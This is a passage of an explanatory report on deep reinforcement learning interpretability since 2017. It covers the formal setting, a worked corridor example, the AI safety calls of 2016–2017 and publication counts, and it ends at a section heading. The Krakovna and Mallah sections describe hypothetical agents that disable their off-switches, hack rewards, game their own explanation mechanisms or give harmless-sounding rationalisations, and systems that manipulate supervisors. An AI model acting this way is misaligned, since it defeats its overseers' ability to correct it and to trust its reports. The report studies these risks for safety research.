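# Interpretability of deep reinforcement learning since 2017: what was called for, what has been published and what has not

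## What it means to explain a reinforcement learning agent's action

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time. Engineers have used it to train systems that play board games and video games, control robots and answer questions in words. The best-known agents are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers rather than rules someone wrote, so a person can watch one act well and have no idea why. Interpretability research on RL tries to explain such behaviour. AI safety researchers asked for this work in 2016 and 2017, and observers still disagree about how much of it followed. Part of the difficulty is that an agent's action has more than one correct explanation.

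### The formal setting

At each step t of an RL problem, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Theorists describe this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. Often the agent has access to only part of the state, called the observation. For instance, a robot in a maze detects the wall ahead but not the floor plan. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

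What the agent has to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

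Most of the theory concerns two averages of this return:

Vπ(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s ]

Qπ(s, a) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

V is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows π. Q is the return to expect if it first takes action a, whatever π would have done, and follows π from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation, which ties each value to the values one step later (the maximum runs over the next actions a′):

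Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

An agent that has these values only needs to take the action with the highest one. It can find them by Q-learning, an algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in one line. After each move, the algorithm shifts the stored value a fraction α of the way towards what the move turned out to bring:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

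For a small problem, an agent can store its Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so deep RL uses a neural network instead. In the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the network computes the Q-values. In A3C, another well-known algorithm, it computes both a policy and an estimate of V. Both algorithms are model-free, meaning that the agent has no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. A model-based agent has such a model and can use it to compare courses of action before it acts.

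### A corridor with five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Entering cell 1 gives a reward of 1, and entering cell 5 gives a reward of 0.5. Either one ends the episode, and no other move gives a reward. The agent starts in cell 4, beside the smaller reward. The worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* is a similar corridor with a single reward; the second reward is added here to give the agent a choice between them.

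With γ = 0.9 the values follow from Bellman's equation, working back from the left end. Moving left from cell 2 pays 1 at once. Moving left from cell 3 pays nothing but leads to cell 2, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from cell 4 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.5 for moving right. The full set of Q-values, with γ = 0.5 for comparison, is:

| Cell | Left (γ = 0.9) | Right (γ = 0.9) | Left (γ = 0.5) | Right (γ = 0.5) |
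|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.9 the agent passes up the nearby reward of 0.5 and walks three cells left to the larger one. At γ = 0.5 it takes the nearby reward. Its choice changes where γ² = 0.5, at γ ≈ 0.71. At γ = 1 both moves from cell 3 have equal value, because delay doesn't reduce the reward and the agent can still reach the larger reward after either move.

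In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in 1998, the observer knows the states, actions and transitions, has the agent's policy or recordings of its behaviour, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Formally, the task is to find an R such that Qπ(s, π(s)) ≥ Qπ(s, a) for every state s and action a, where Q is the value under R and π(s) is the action the agent takes. For example, if γ is 0.9 and only the two ends give a reward, an observer who sees the agent move left from cell 4 can conclude that the left reward is at least 1.23 times the right one. The observer can't determine the exact rewards, because 1 and 0.5 fit the behaviour as well as 10 and 5 do.

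### Why did it go left?

The corridor now also has a lamp, which is on when the larger reward is at the left end and off when the experimenter has swapped the two rewards. The agent observes its own cell, the lamp and the colour of the walls, which is irrelevant. In this example, the lamp is on, γ is 0.9, and the agent in cell 4 goes left.

Suppose an agent goes left when a lamp is on. It would go right if the lamp were off in its observation, but repainting the walls would not change its action. "It went left because the lamp was on" is then a true explanation that identifies the input that mattered. For agents that play from images, saliency maps present this kind of explanation as a heat map over the image.

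It is equally true that the agent went left because it estimated the future reward at 0.81 for left and 0.5 for right. How closely this explanation matches the actual decision depends on the agent's design. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so comparing the two numbers is the last step of its choice. In A3C, the network outputs both a policy and a value estimate, and the agent uses the policy to pick its action. The value estimate shaped the policy during training but plays no part in choosing the action afterward.

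A full account would also name the internal computation that produced the move, and two different agents could have made this move in cell 4. A table agent stores twelve numbers, one for each combination of cell, lamp setting and move. It looked up two of them and chose the move with the larger number. A look-ahead agent instead stores where each move leads and the reward at each end under each lamp setting. At every step it goes through possible walks, adds up the discounted rewards along each, and takes the first move of the best one. Both agents make the same move in every cell, whether the lamp is on or off, and the expected returns behind their choices are equal.

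The two agents behave differently when the rewards change. Suppose the left end, with the lamp on, now gives a reward of 0.2 instead of 1, and each agent walks there once and receives it. In the table agent, Q-learning changes only the value of moving left from cell 2, because it updated the values for the two earlier moves before the lower reward arrived. The value of moving left from cell 4 is still 0.81, so the agent goes left again on the next run. The look-ahead agent has replaced the reward in its model. It now calculates that walking to the left end is worth 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162, which is less than 0.5, so it goes right on the next run.

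Suppose an observer had said beforehand that the agent "looked ahead and saw the bigger reward". This explanation would have been plausible for either agent, because people find it convincing and it was consistent with the behaviour up to then. But it is faithful for only one of them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the action. Unfaithful explanations are hard to detect because they can still predict actions well in familiar conditions.

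Researchers cannot look up a real network's computation in a table. Nor can they infer it from the training method, since a network that learned without a built-in model may or may not have come to compute something like a look-ahead. They therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers its units pass on as it processes an input. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a chosen concept, such as "the lamp is on", from those activations. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a short online survey, explains that the probe is usually linear and too simple to compute the concept itself, so if it succeeds, the activations must already represent the concept. This does not show that the network uses the concept.

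Researchers can address that with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations to test whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. In the corridor with the lamp on, overwriting the table agent's 0.81 with 0.4 reverses its move only in cell 4, while overwriting the left-hand payoff in the look-ahead agent's model with 0.2 reverses its move in all three cells. Probes and interventions of this sort both require a researcher to guess in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder reduces the guessing. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and people then try to work out what each feature stands for.

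### Why an image classifier is easier to explain

At a single step, a reinforcement learning agent is much like an image classifier, which takes in a picture and returns a label. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the opacity of both to the black-box model inside them, and notes that a method built to explain a classifier's prediction can also explain an agent's choice of action in a particular state. Agents are harder to explain because, unlike a classifier, they don't finish after one output, and the difficulty comes from what surrounds each step.

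First, an action's consequences are delayed. In chess, the example in *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021), every reward is 0 until checkmate, when the agent receives +1 or −1. The agent then has to work out which of its many moves deserve the credit or the blame, a problem known as credit assignment (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Anyone trying to explain an opening move faces the same problem. The input and the network's parameters are enough to explain a classifier's label, but the reasons for an agent's move can lie in its past or in a future that depends on its own later moves. The step from cell 4 to cell 3 earns no reward and leads to a cell that is not next to a reward, so it makes sense only as the first of three steps.

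The agent's choices also determine the data it learns from. According to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), an action may affect the next situation and all subsequent rewards as well as the immediate one, which breaks the usual machine learning assumption that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. People explaining a classifier can inspect its training data. If it mistakes huskies for wolves, they can look at the training pictures and find the snow in the background. An RL agent has no training set in that sense, only the experience gathered by its earlier policies. If the corridor agent settled early on going left, it has rarely entered cell 5 since, and its estimate of what lies there may rest on a few visits.

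One must also decide how much of an agent's behaviour to explain, since it extends over a sequence of actions. Saulières sorts the literature by whether it explains a single action in a given situation, a particular stretch of interaction, or the policy as a whole. "The lamp was on" is enough to explain one step, but an explanation of the policy has to cover what the agent does from every cell, including when the lamp is off.

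*Explainability in reinforcement learning* concludes from such differences that RL is inherently harder to explain than supervised learning. That seems right for an agent's long-run behaviour and for how the agent learned it. It is less clear for the internal computation behind one action, because there a neural network is processing a single input and the tools developed for classifiers work with little change.

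### Readable designs, post-hoc explanations and the words for them

There are two broad ways to get an explanation. A designer can build the agent so that people can read its policy directly, as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. For the corridor at γ = 0.9, the single rule "if the lamp is on, go left; otherwise, go right" is enough. If the agent selects its moves by that rule, reading it gives a faithful explanation without further analysis. Alternatively, researchers can produce a post-hoc explanation after training, without redesigning the agent.

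A policy's form does not by itself make it readable. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) ask whether a human could simulate the model's workings, and note that a very deep decision tree fails this test while a neural network with only a few hidden units may pass. Readability also does not guarantee faithfulness. A common post-hoc method is to train a readable model to imitate an opaque one. The one-line rule about the lamp imitates both the table agent and the look-ahead agent perfectly, but it does not describe how either agent computes its actions.

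Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for post-hoc work, usually through a proxy, though they acknowledge that many authors treat the words as synonyms. The survey of *Post-Hoc Approaches* uses "interpretability" for the post-hoc work that they call explainability. Saulières includes both readable designs and post-hoc methods under "explainable reinforcement learning" (XRL), the name under which much of the field has published since the late 2010s. In this report, "interpretability" covers all attempts to make an agent's behaviour understandable, and XRL is the name of that research field. "Readable" describes agents whose policy a person can follow as it stands, and "post-hoc" describes explanations produced after training. "Mechanistic interpretability" is the narrower term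 for post-hoc work that seeks to identify the internal parts of a network and the algorithm they carry out, and so tries to distinguish the table agent from the look-ahead agent.

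## What AI safety agendas and workshops asked for in 2016 and 2017

Calls for research to explain RL agents came from two research agendas, a US military programme and a few talks at machine learning conferences. Most were only a sentence or two long. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, made the most detailed one in a talk on the subject in December 2017.

### Two research agendas

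Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways an AI system could cause accidents, meaning harm that its designers did not intend. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects), or close its eyes to avoid seeing mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because people can't check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying things out (safe exploration), or take habits that were safe in the office to a factory floor (distributional shift). They expected such problems to matter more as RL improved, and some arise only in RL.

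"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions interpretability near its end, as "transparency", in a list of related problems separate from its main five. The list also includes privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. Amodei and colleagues give transparency one question, about how to understand complicated machine learning systems, and four references, all on visualising what neural networks have learned and none on RL. They call research on the listed topics urgent but suggest experiments only for their own five problems.

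"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) includes one proposal about the transparency of agents, a "reward autoencoder", in its discussion of side effects. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one of which turns data into a code while the other reconstructs the data from it. Here the data would be the agent's reward function and the code would be its actions, so training would favour behaviour from which an observer can easily infer the goal, which would also make inverse reinforcement learning easier. If a robot breaks a vase while moving a box across a room, an observer can't be sure whether it was rewarded for moving the box or breaking the vase. The goal is clearer if the robot goes around the vase. The paper calls this "goal transparency", but proposes it as a way to limit side effects and gives it a single paragraph.

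Half a year later, Richard Mallah tried to map the whole field in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). He wrote it for a conference held that January by the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In a separate two-sentence entry on "Transparent Reinforcement Learners", he predicts that techniques for analysing and reporting on the policies of RL agents will become more important as RL spreads. He also suggests that transparent agents could help with "informed oversight", the problem of how a supervisor can judge a system that may be capable enough to manipulate the supervisor.

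In neighbouring entries, Mallah wrote that monitoring should help people understand what an agent is doing, why, and what alternatives it has considered. One option was to train a system to produce a report with each action, to help the operator evaluate the action. He also warned that a system might learn to game the mechanism that produces its explanations.

In cooperative IRL, a human and an agent work together towards goals that only the human knows at the start, and the agent has to infer them. In another entry, Mallah described it as an open challenge to determine which parts of what the agent infers are deep values, which are only means to an end and which are incidental. For instance, an agent that watches someone drive to work every day might conclude that the person values driving, when they only want to get to the office.

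The document is a catalogue with well over a hundred entries, so a place in it says little about priority.

### DARPA's programme and the conference workshops

In May 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Explainable AI (XAI) research programme, part of which focused on autonomous agents. Sam Greydanus worked on the programme as a visiting researcher at Oregon State University. He had trained three agents to play Atari games at a high level, and he wrote that his job was to find out what they had learned. His group developed a new kind of saliency map for this purpose and gave a talk on it at an interpretability workshop that December.

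That workshop was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. A year earlier, interpretability and agent safety had been largely separate subjects there. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) counted the interpretability workshop among the events on near-term safety. Of the six papers she picked out on long-term safety, four were related to inverse reinforcement learning, two were about safe exploration, and none was about explaining an agent's decisions. She hoped for more variety the following year.

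The 2017 workshops brought more talks on interpretability, but the material still online contains no request specific to RL. At a NIPS workshop on safety-critical environments, Doshi-Velez (2017) gave a talk titled *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable*, about healthcare and about how the law could hold the creators of AI systems to account. Her abstract is a general call for explanation and does not mention RL. Only the title of Saria's (2017) talk is still online: *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* Amodei (2017) spoke at the same workshop, and Koh (2017) spoke at an ICML workshop on human interpretability, but the conference pages list no title for either talk.

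NIPS 2017 also had a workshop on long-term safety, Aligned AI. Krakovna described it in her report on the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017). Her favourite talks were by Ian Goodfellow, on inputs that fool neural networks, and by Gillian Hadfield, on what designers of reward functions can learn from the economics of incomplete contracts. By her account, neither speaker discussed how to explain an agent's behaviour.

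### Krakovna's questions

Krakovna connected interpretability to safety at the conference's symposium on interpretable machine learning. According to her report, understanding a system can help people check that its safe behaviour will carry over to new situations and find the causes of unsafe behaviour when it occurs. She then went through some known safety problems and asked what one would want to see inside an agent.

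Krakovna's first example was the off-switch. An agent that would lose reward by being switched off has a reason to prevent it, so safety researchers would like to build agents that are indifferent to being switched off. She suggested checking whether an agent represents its off-switch and whether it uses that representation in its decisions, because behaviour alone can mislead. Suppose two agents have behaved identically so far and never touched their off-switches. Only one represents its switch, and it has never been in a situation where disabling the switch would increase its reward. If such a situation arises, only that agent is likely to cause trouble. Of the tools described earlier, a probe could look for the representation, and an intervention could test whether the agent uses it.

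For side effects and safe exploration, she wanted to identify representations of irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck". She pointed out that existing work on representations relied on visualisation, but safety-relevant concepts are often difficult to visualise. For example, a smashed vase and a robot wedged in a corner look nothing alike. They are similar in that the agent can't undo them, which depends on what can happen next rather than on how they look.

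She also asked whether features peculiar to the training environment influence an agent's particular decisions. In the corridor example, the walls might have been red in training whenever the larger reward was on the left. An agent could then have learned to follow the wall colour instead of the lamp, and it would go wrong if someone repainted the walls. Krakovna asked the same about features that indicate a dangerous state nearby. It is less obvious which answer is desirable in that case, since an agent needs to respond to signs of danger to avoid it.

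Her last question was how an agent that can explain its actions in words would explain reward hacking, or going out of its way to disable its off-switch. The agent's answer need not be faithful. If training rewards explanations that people like, the agent may learn to give a harmless-sounding reason for a harmful act, which is the kind of gaming that Mallah had warned about.

Krakovna thought that safety could help interpretability research in return. The symposium ended with a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability, and researchers disagreed about what the word meant. Krakovna proposed defining it, for safety purposes, as understanding that helps ensure systems are safe. A heat map that viewers find convincing would not meet this definition if they could not use it to predict or prevent bad behaviour. She described no experiments that would answer her questions and did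 not say which agents researchers should study first.

### The list of requests

These sources contain eight requests that are specific to RL agents or to the inference of rewards:

1. Amodei and colleagues: train agents so that an observer can easily infer their goals from their actions.
2. Mallah: develop techniques for analysing and reporting on the policies that RL agents learn, which may help supervisors to judge them.
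3. Mallah: work out which parts of a person's inferred goals are deep values, which are means to an end and which are incidental.
4. Greydanus, on his task in DARPA's programme: find out what strategies trained game-playing agents have learned.
5. Krakovna: find out whether an agent represents its off-switch and uses that representation in its decisions.
6. Krakovna: identify an agent's representations of irreversible states.
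7. Krakovna: find out whether features peculiar to training, or features that signal danger, influence an agent's decisions.
8. Krakovna: see how an agent that can explain itself in words explains its own bad behaviour.

Two other calls are about machine learning in general:

9. Amodei and colleagues: understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing.
10. Doshi-Velez: use explanation to hold the creators of AI systems accountable.

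Half of the requests about RL come from one talk, so they don't amount to a broad campaign. It is also easier to tell whether later work has met some requests than others. Researchers can determine whether a particular agent uses a representation of its off-switch, for example, but the request for better techniques for reporting on policies can never be fully met, because better techniques are always possible.

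### What a deep Q-network had already revealed

Mallah cited two papers from the same group at the Technion in Israel as examples of work on transparent RL agents. In *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), Nir Ben Zrihem, Tom Zahavy and Shie Mannor turned the activations of a DQN into a simplified model of its behaviour on two Atari games. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) included some of those results in a longer study of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman.

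For each game, they trained a DQN, let it play, and recorded 120,000 game states, along with the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer for each state. They then mapped the states with t-SNE, which places states with similar activations close together. To find out what the states in a cluster had in common, they coloured the points by features extracted by hand, such as the position of the ball or the number of lives left. They also made saliency maps by computing the derivative of the network's value estimate with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would alter the estimate.

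In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side, so that the ball gets above the wall and stays there, hitting bricks safely. On the map, the states in which the agent was digging on the left were in different clusters from the states after the tunnel was open. Once the agent entered the digging clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished.

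Seaquest was the game the DQN played badly, scoring about 5,000 against about 100,000 for human experts. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Shooting earns points immediately, while rescuing divers earns points only after the player has collected six and brought them to the surface. Zahavy and colleagues found that the agent's value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies but did not rise when there was a diver to collect. The agent never collected more than two divers. In one saliency map a diver stood out, but the agent was shooting at it as if it were an enemy.

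The saliency maps also showed that the networks based their value estimates partly on the digits of the on-screen score, which bears on Krakovna's question about features peculiar to training. In Breakout, a player who clears the wall gets a second one, and only the score distinguishes the two screens. Each wall is worth 448 points, and the best agents of the time scored around 450 in total. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the agents had become too dependent on the score digits to carry their skill over to the second wall. They left this as a hypothesis and recommended testing it by training an agent without those pixels.

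To find the clusters automatically, they adapted a standard clustering algorithm to take account of time. It assigns the state at time t to the cluster whose centre μ gives the smallest value of

Σ ‖xⱼ − μ‖², summed over j from t − w to t + w

where xⱼ is the position of the state at time j. States that follow each other in play therefore tend to end up in the same cluster. The authors treated each passage from one cluster to another as a skill, and they estimated from the recordings how often the agent chose each one. The result was a small diagram of the policy, with 15 to 25 clusters instead of 120,000 states. The values they calculated from the diagram were close to the DQN's own estimates. As a further check, they built 10,000 diagrams from random clusters, and none scored better than theirs on all their criteria.

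Zahavy and colleagues concluded that a DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to do so. Their maps support this conclusion less strongly than they support the descriptions of how the network plays. The maps show that activations differ between stages of the game, but a network that only estimated future reward could produce much the same clusters, because states at the same stage tend to lead to similar rewards. Such maps could not distinguish the table agent from the look-ahead agent in the corridor.

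In 2017 Greydanus wrote that his research group was surprised by how little work there was on understanding deep RL models, and knew of "just one strong paper on the topic". He did not name it in the text, but he described t-SNE plots, saliency maps made from derivatives and a method for extracting a Markov decision process from a DQN, which fits *Graying the black box*. He complained that non-experts could learn little from it. He was judging quality, not counting everything published, and *Graying the black box* itself mentions a 2001 method for visualising Markov processes and saliency maps from 2015 that compared two versions of the DQN. Still, his remark agrees with Mallah's entry, where the only examples were two overlapping papers from one group.

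### Interpretability in the 2018 reward-modelling agenda

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, November 2018) set out a plan for training agents on tasks too complicated for anyone to write down as a reward function. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from the feedback to score behaviour, and the agent learns by RL to earn high scores. The plan assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

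Leike and colleagues named interpretability as one of five ways to establish trust in the resulting agents, along with design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. In the one paragraph they devoted to it, they wrote that neural networks were still mostly black boxes but that recent work gave reason for optimism. They cited preliminary studies, including the t-SNE maps of Zahavy and colleagues and the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues. They also imagined that a developer could one day use evidence of interpretability as a safety certificate to convince outsiders that a system deserves trust.

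In their discussion of design choices, Leike and colleagues argued that people who understand the reward model know what the agent is trying to accomplish. They also argued that the reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy if evaluating outcomes is easier than producing behaviour. This is true of the corridor, where the reward function has four numbers, one for each end under each lamp setting, while the table agent stores twelve. It is less certain for harder tasks, because a learned reward model is usually a neural network too. Even if grading essays is easier than writing them, a network that grades them well may be no easier to interpret than one that writes them.

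Their evidence on reward models came from testing. They reproduced results from nine Atari games that compared the learned reward with the real score. The two agreed well in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert and poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. This kind of comparison can show that a reward model is wrong, but not what it has learned instead. It also requires a true score, which is missing from the tasks for which they proposed reward modelling.

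They suggested two more ways to make agents easier to understand. One part of an agent could write a readable plan for the user to approve, and another part could carry it out. Or designers could train a reward model to represent concepts in natural language, which might suit abstract concepts better than pictures do. They noted that the second idea would need special training, which would have to avoid producing rationalisations. Krakovna's question about agents' own explanations raises the same problem.

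People can fully understand a reward model and still not know what the policy has learned. Suppose the lamp in the corridor was always on during training and the larger reward was always at the left end. An agent that had learned to follow the lamp would earn the same reward as one that had learned to always go left. If the lamp were then turned off and the rewards swapped, the second agent would still walk competently to the left end, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. An observer could not have predicted this failure from the reward function, because it is the same for both agents.

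## Did publication slow down after 2017?

Since 2017, several people interested in AI safety have complained that hardly anyone studies how to explain RL agents, while academic reviewers of the same research say the field is growing quickly. The two groups may not disagree, because a "slowdown" could mean that researchers published fewer papers, that RL made up a smaller share of interpretability research, that safety researchers did less of the work, or that fewer papers examined what happens inside an agent's network. The available counts are good enough to test only the first of these.

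### Complaints of neglect

Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) made the complaint in a post for the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. They asked which kinds of interpretability would help with various plans for making advanced AI safe. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers combine people and existing AI systems to get better results than either could alone, train a new system to reproduce those results, and repeat. A tool for this plan might only need to compare each new system with the previous one, because the developers already trust the first one. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who would want to know what is influencing a debater at a given moment. For reward modelling, the plan of Leike and colleagues, looking inside the successive reward models would help. Most of the plans involve creating or understanding agents,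 so Kirk and colleagues thought more research on interpreting RL agents could help with alignment in general.

They then considered whether mainstream machine learning researchers would do this work anyway, in which case safety researchers would do better to work on something else. They thought not, because there was little research on interpreting RL agents. A reader replied that some people on DeepMind's safety team were working on it, but granted that they were few compared with the whole RL community. One of the post's authors agreed, and added that there was more of this research than there used to be.

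The next year, two university researchers summarised 70 interpretability papers for the same forum. They were surprised to have come across so few about RL agents, because they thought the subject might be the most important part of interpretability for people concerned with long-term safety. Most of the work they had seen applied methods developed for classifiers, and they thought the area was too new to tell which approaches were promising. They had not picked the 70 papers at random, so the small number on RL doesn't measure how much had been published.

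A later list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability contains the narrower complaint that its author had not seen much work of this kind on RL agents. It names two main papers that had tried to reverse-engineer them. The author, who specialised in language models, described these views on RL as fairly uninformed.

Some academic sources also describe RL as understudied. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet et al., 2021) says that researchers had not extensively studied how explainable AI can help people understand models other than classifiers, such as RL agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, an undated web page by a researcher in the field, calls deep RL one of the least studied settings in explainable AI. Both compare RL with the rest of explainable AI, so neither shows whether publication on RL slowed down.

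None of these writers gives yearly figures or claims that output fell, and no source found for this report documents a fall after 2017. The idea that the number of papers slowed down is therefore based on impression.

### A systematic review and a run of surveys

The most careful count is in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a systematic review, in which the reviewer sets the inclusion criteria in advance and reports the search method so that others can repeat it. Bekkemoen searched titles and abstracts in five academic databases for "reinforcement learning" together with any of eleven terms, such as "explainable", "interpretable", "transparent" and "black box". Bekkemoen included only peer-reviewed studies in English that focused on explaining RL, and excluded those that produced an explanation only as a by-product or that studied several agents learning together.

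Bekkemoen kept 136 studies after screening abstracts and then full texts. Checking the papers those studies cited, and the papers that cited them, added 53 more, for a total of 189. Almost all were published between 2017 and mid-2022.

Bekkemoen's selection process produced 121 studies in October 2021 and 183 when repeated in July 2022, an increase of about half in nine months. Some of the additional studies may be older ones that the databases were slow to list, but a field in decline would be unlikely to gain so many in that time.

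The number of surveys has also grown. In 2020, Puiutta and Veith wrote in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet published an overview of XRL methods. In 2022, Milani, Topin and colleagues began their survey by describing XRL as an emerging subfield that had attracted considerable attention. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL) Resources*, a public reading list that supplements Bekkemoen's review, contains 16 surveys: two each for 2020, 2021 and 2022, four for 2023 and six for 2024. Surveys are limited evidence of growth, however, because they describe earlier research and can keep appearing after that research has slowed.

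The largest survey is by Saulières, who reviewed over 250 papers published up to 2024. Saulières found them in 12 earlier surveys, in the references of the papers those surveys covered, and through Google Scholar. Bekkemoen's review is not among the 12, so the two collections are partly independent, although they must share many papers.

The difference between 189 and 250 doesn't measure growth from 2022 to 2024, because Saulières set no starting year and included some papers whose authors were not trying to explain anything. For example, 20 of the papers are about hierarchical policies, in which one policy chooses among several simpler ones, but only 12 of them focus on making the policy interpretable. Most of the other eight aim at better performance, and Saulières included them because their structure could also help with explanation.

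### Papers per year

The table below shows three sets of yearly figures. The first covers the only three of Bekkemoen's twenty categories that have studies in every year: agents designed to be readable, methods built into the agent that identify which parts of the input mattered, and methods applied after training that do the same. The second is the number of papers on the reading list, excluding surveys. The third is the number of works that Saulières lists as readable policies or readable imitations of opaque ones.

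| Year | Three categories of the systematic review | Reading list | Readable policies and imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 2019 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| 2020 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| 2021 | 20 | 53 | 17 |
| 2022 | 11 (part of the year) | 50 | 10 |
| 2023 | not covered | 32 | 4 |
| 2024 | not covered | 21 | 4 |

In all three columns, the number of papers at least tripled between 2017 and 2019 and stayed above its 2017 level through 2022. In the three categories from Bekkemoen, it doubled again in 2021. The figure of 11 for 2022 covers only about half the year, so the publication rate was roughly the same as in 2021. The reading list has about ten times as many papers for 2021 as for 2017. That multiple is large partly because the list has only five papers for 2017, but the annual count rose by 48, which is too much to explain by chance in which papers the compilers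 found.

The closest thing to a documented fall comes after 2022, when the number of entries on the reading list drops from 50 to 32 and then to 21, and the number of readable policies drops from 10 to 4. If these figures were complete, they would show a slowdown that began five years later than supposed.

The figures from Saulières are probably not complete. They depend heavily on 12 earlier surveys, which appeared between 2020 and 2024. Any of these surveys could have included a paper from 2019, but a paper from 2024 came out too late for most of them. Google Scholar searches may have found some of the missing papers, but Saulières doesn't report how many they added.

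The reading list's compiler could draw on the systematic search of five databases for papers up to the middle of 2022. For later years, the compiler describes no such search and invites readers to report missing papers. An earlier version of the list had 25 papers for 2023 and 4 for 2024. A copy from June 2025 has 32 and 21, while the totals for 2022 and earlier are unchanged, so the recent figures were still growing. The 2023 total remains well below the 2022 total, which could reflect a real decline or less thorough searching. Neither collection covers 2025 or 2026.

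### Could the growth be an artefact?

Several features of the counts might exaggerate the growth. Bekkemoen chose to start the review's window in 2017 because few XRL studies existed before then, other reviews already covered those few, and DARPA launched its XAI programme that year. The review therefore can't show whether 2017 was a high or low year compared with 2016, but it can still show whether publication slowed after 2017.

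The other two collections have no fixed starting year but contain little from before 2017. The reading list has one earlier paper, the 2016 study of deep Q-networks by Zahavy and colleagues. Of the roughly 90 readable policies and imitations that Saulières lists, eight are from before 2017, and the oldest is from 2001. These sources show no sign of an earlier peak, though older papers may be harder to find.

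A new name could also make a field appear to grow. DARPA's programme popularised the term "explainable AI", so researchers who would once have described a method as visualising or simplifying a policy may have started to call it explainable. A keyword search would then find more papers even if the amount of work had not changed. Bekkemoen's review allows a partial check, because its original search terms did not include "XRL". A new search with that term in July 2023 raised the total only from 183 to 189 studies, so the abbreviation by itself made little difference. More general words, such as "explainable", could still have had an effect, since they were among the search terms from the start. However, 53 of the 189 studies came from following citations, which can turn up papers that use none of the search terms.

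The exclusions, by contrast, make the total smaller. Bekkemoen left out papers without peer review, and so most of what people publish on forums and company websites. Bekkemoen also left out work in which explanation was a by-product, which particularly lowers the count of readable agents. Researchers sometimes give an agent a simple, readable policy because such a policy learns from less data or copes better with new situations, and Bekkemoen notes that the category would be larger if it included this work.

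The exclusion of multi-agent studies probably matters less, because *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes existing work on XRL as mostly about single agents. Bekkemoen also selected all the studies alone, but later rechecked the selections and discussed the uncertain ones with someone else. A different reviewer might have included 150 studies or 230, but would have needed to reject mostly recent papers for the number of publications to fall over time instead of rise.

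Changing fashions in wording may explain some of the increase, but probably not a tenfold one. More researchers published work on explaining RL agents in 2021 and 2022 than in 2017, and the claim that the number of papers fell after 2017 is wrong at least through 2022. It is unclear whether the number has fallen since then.

### A smaller share of interpretability research?

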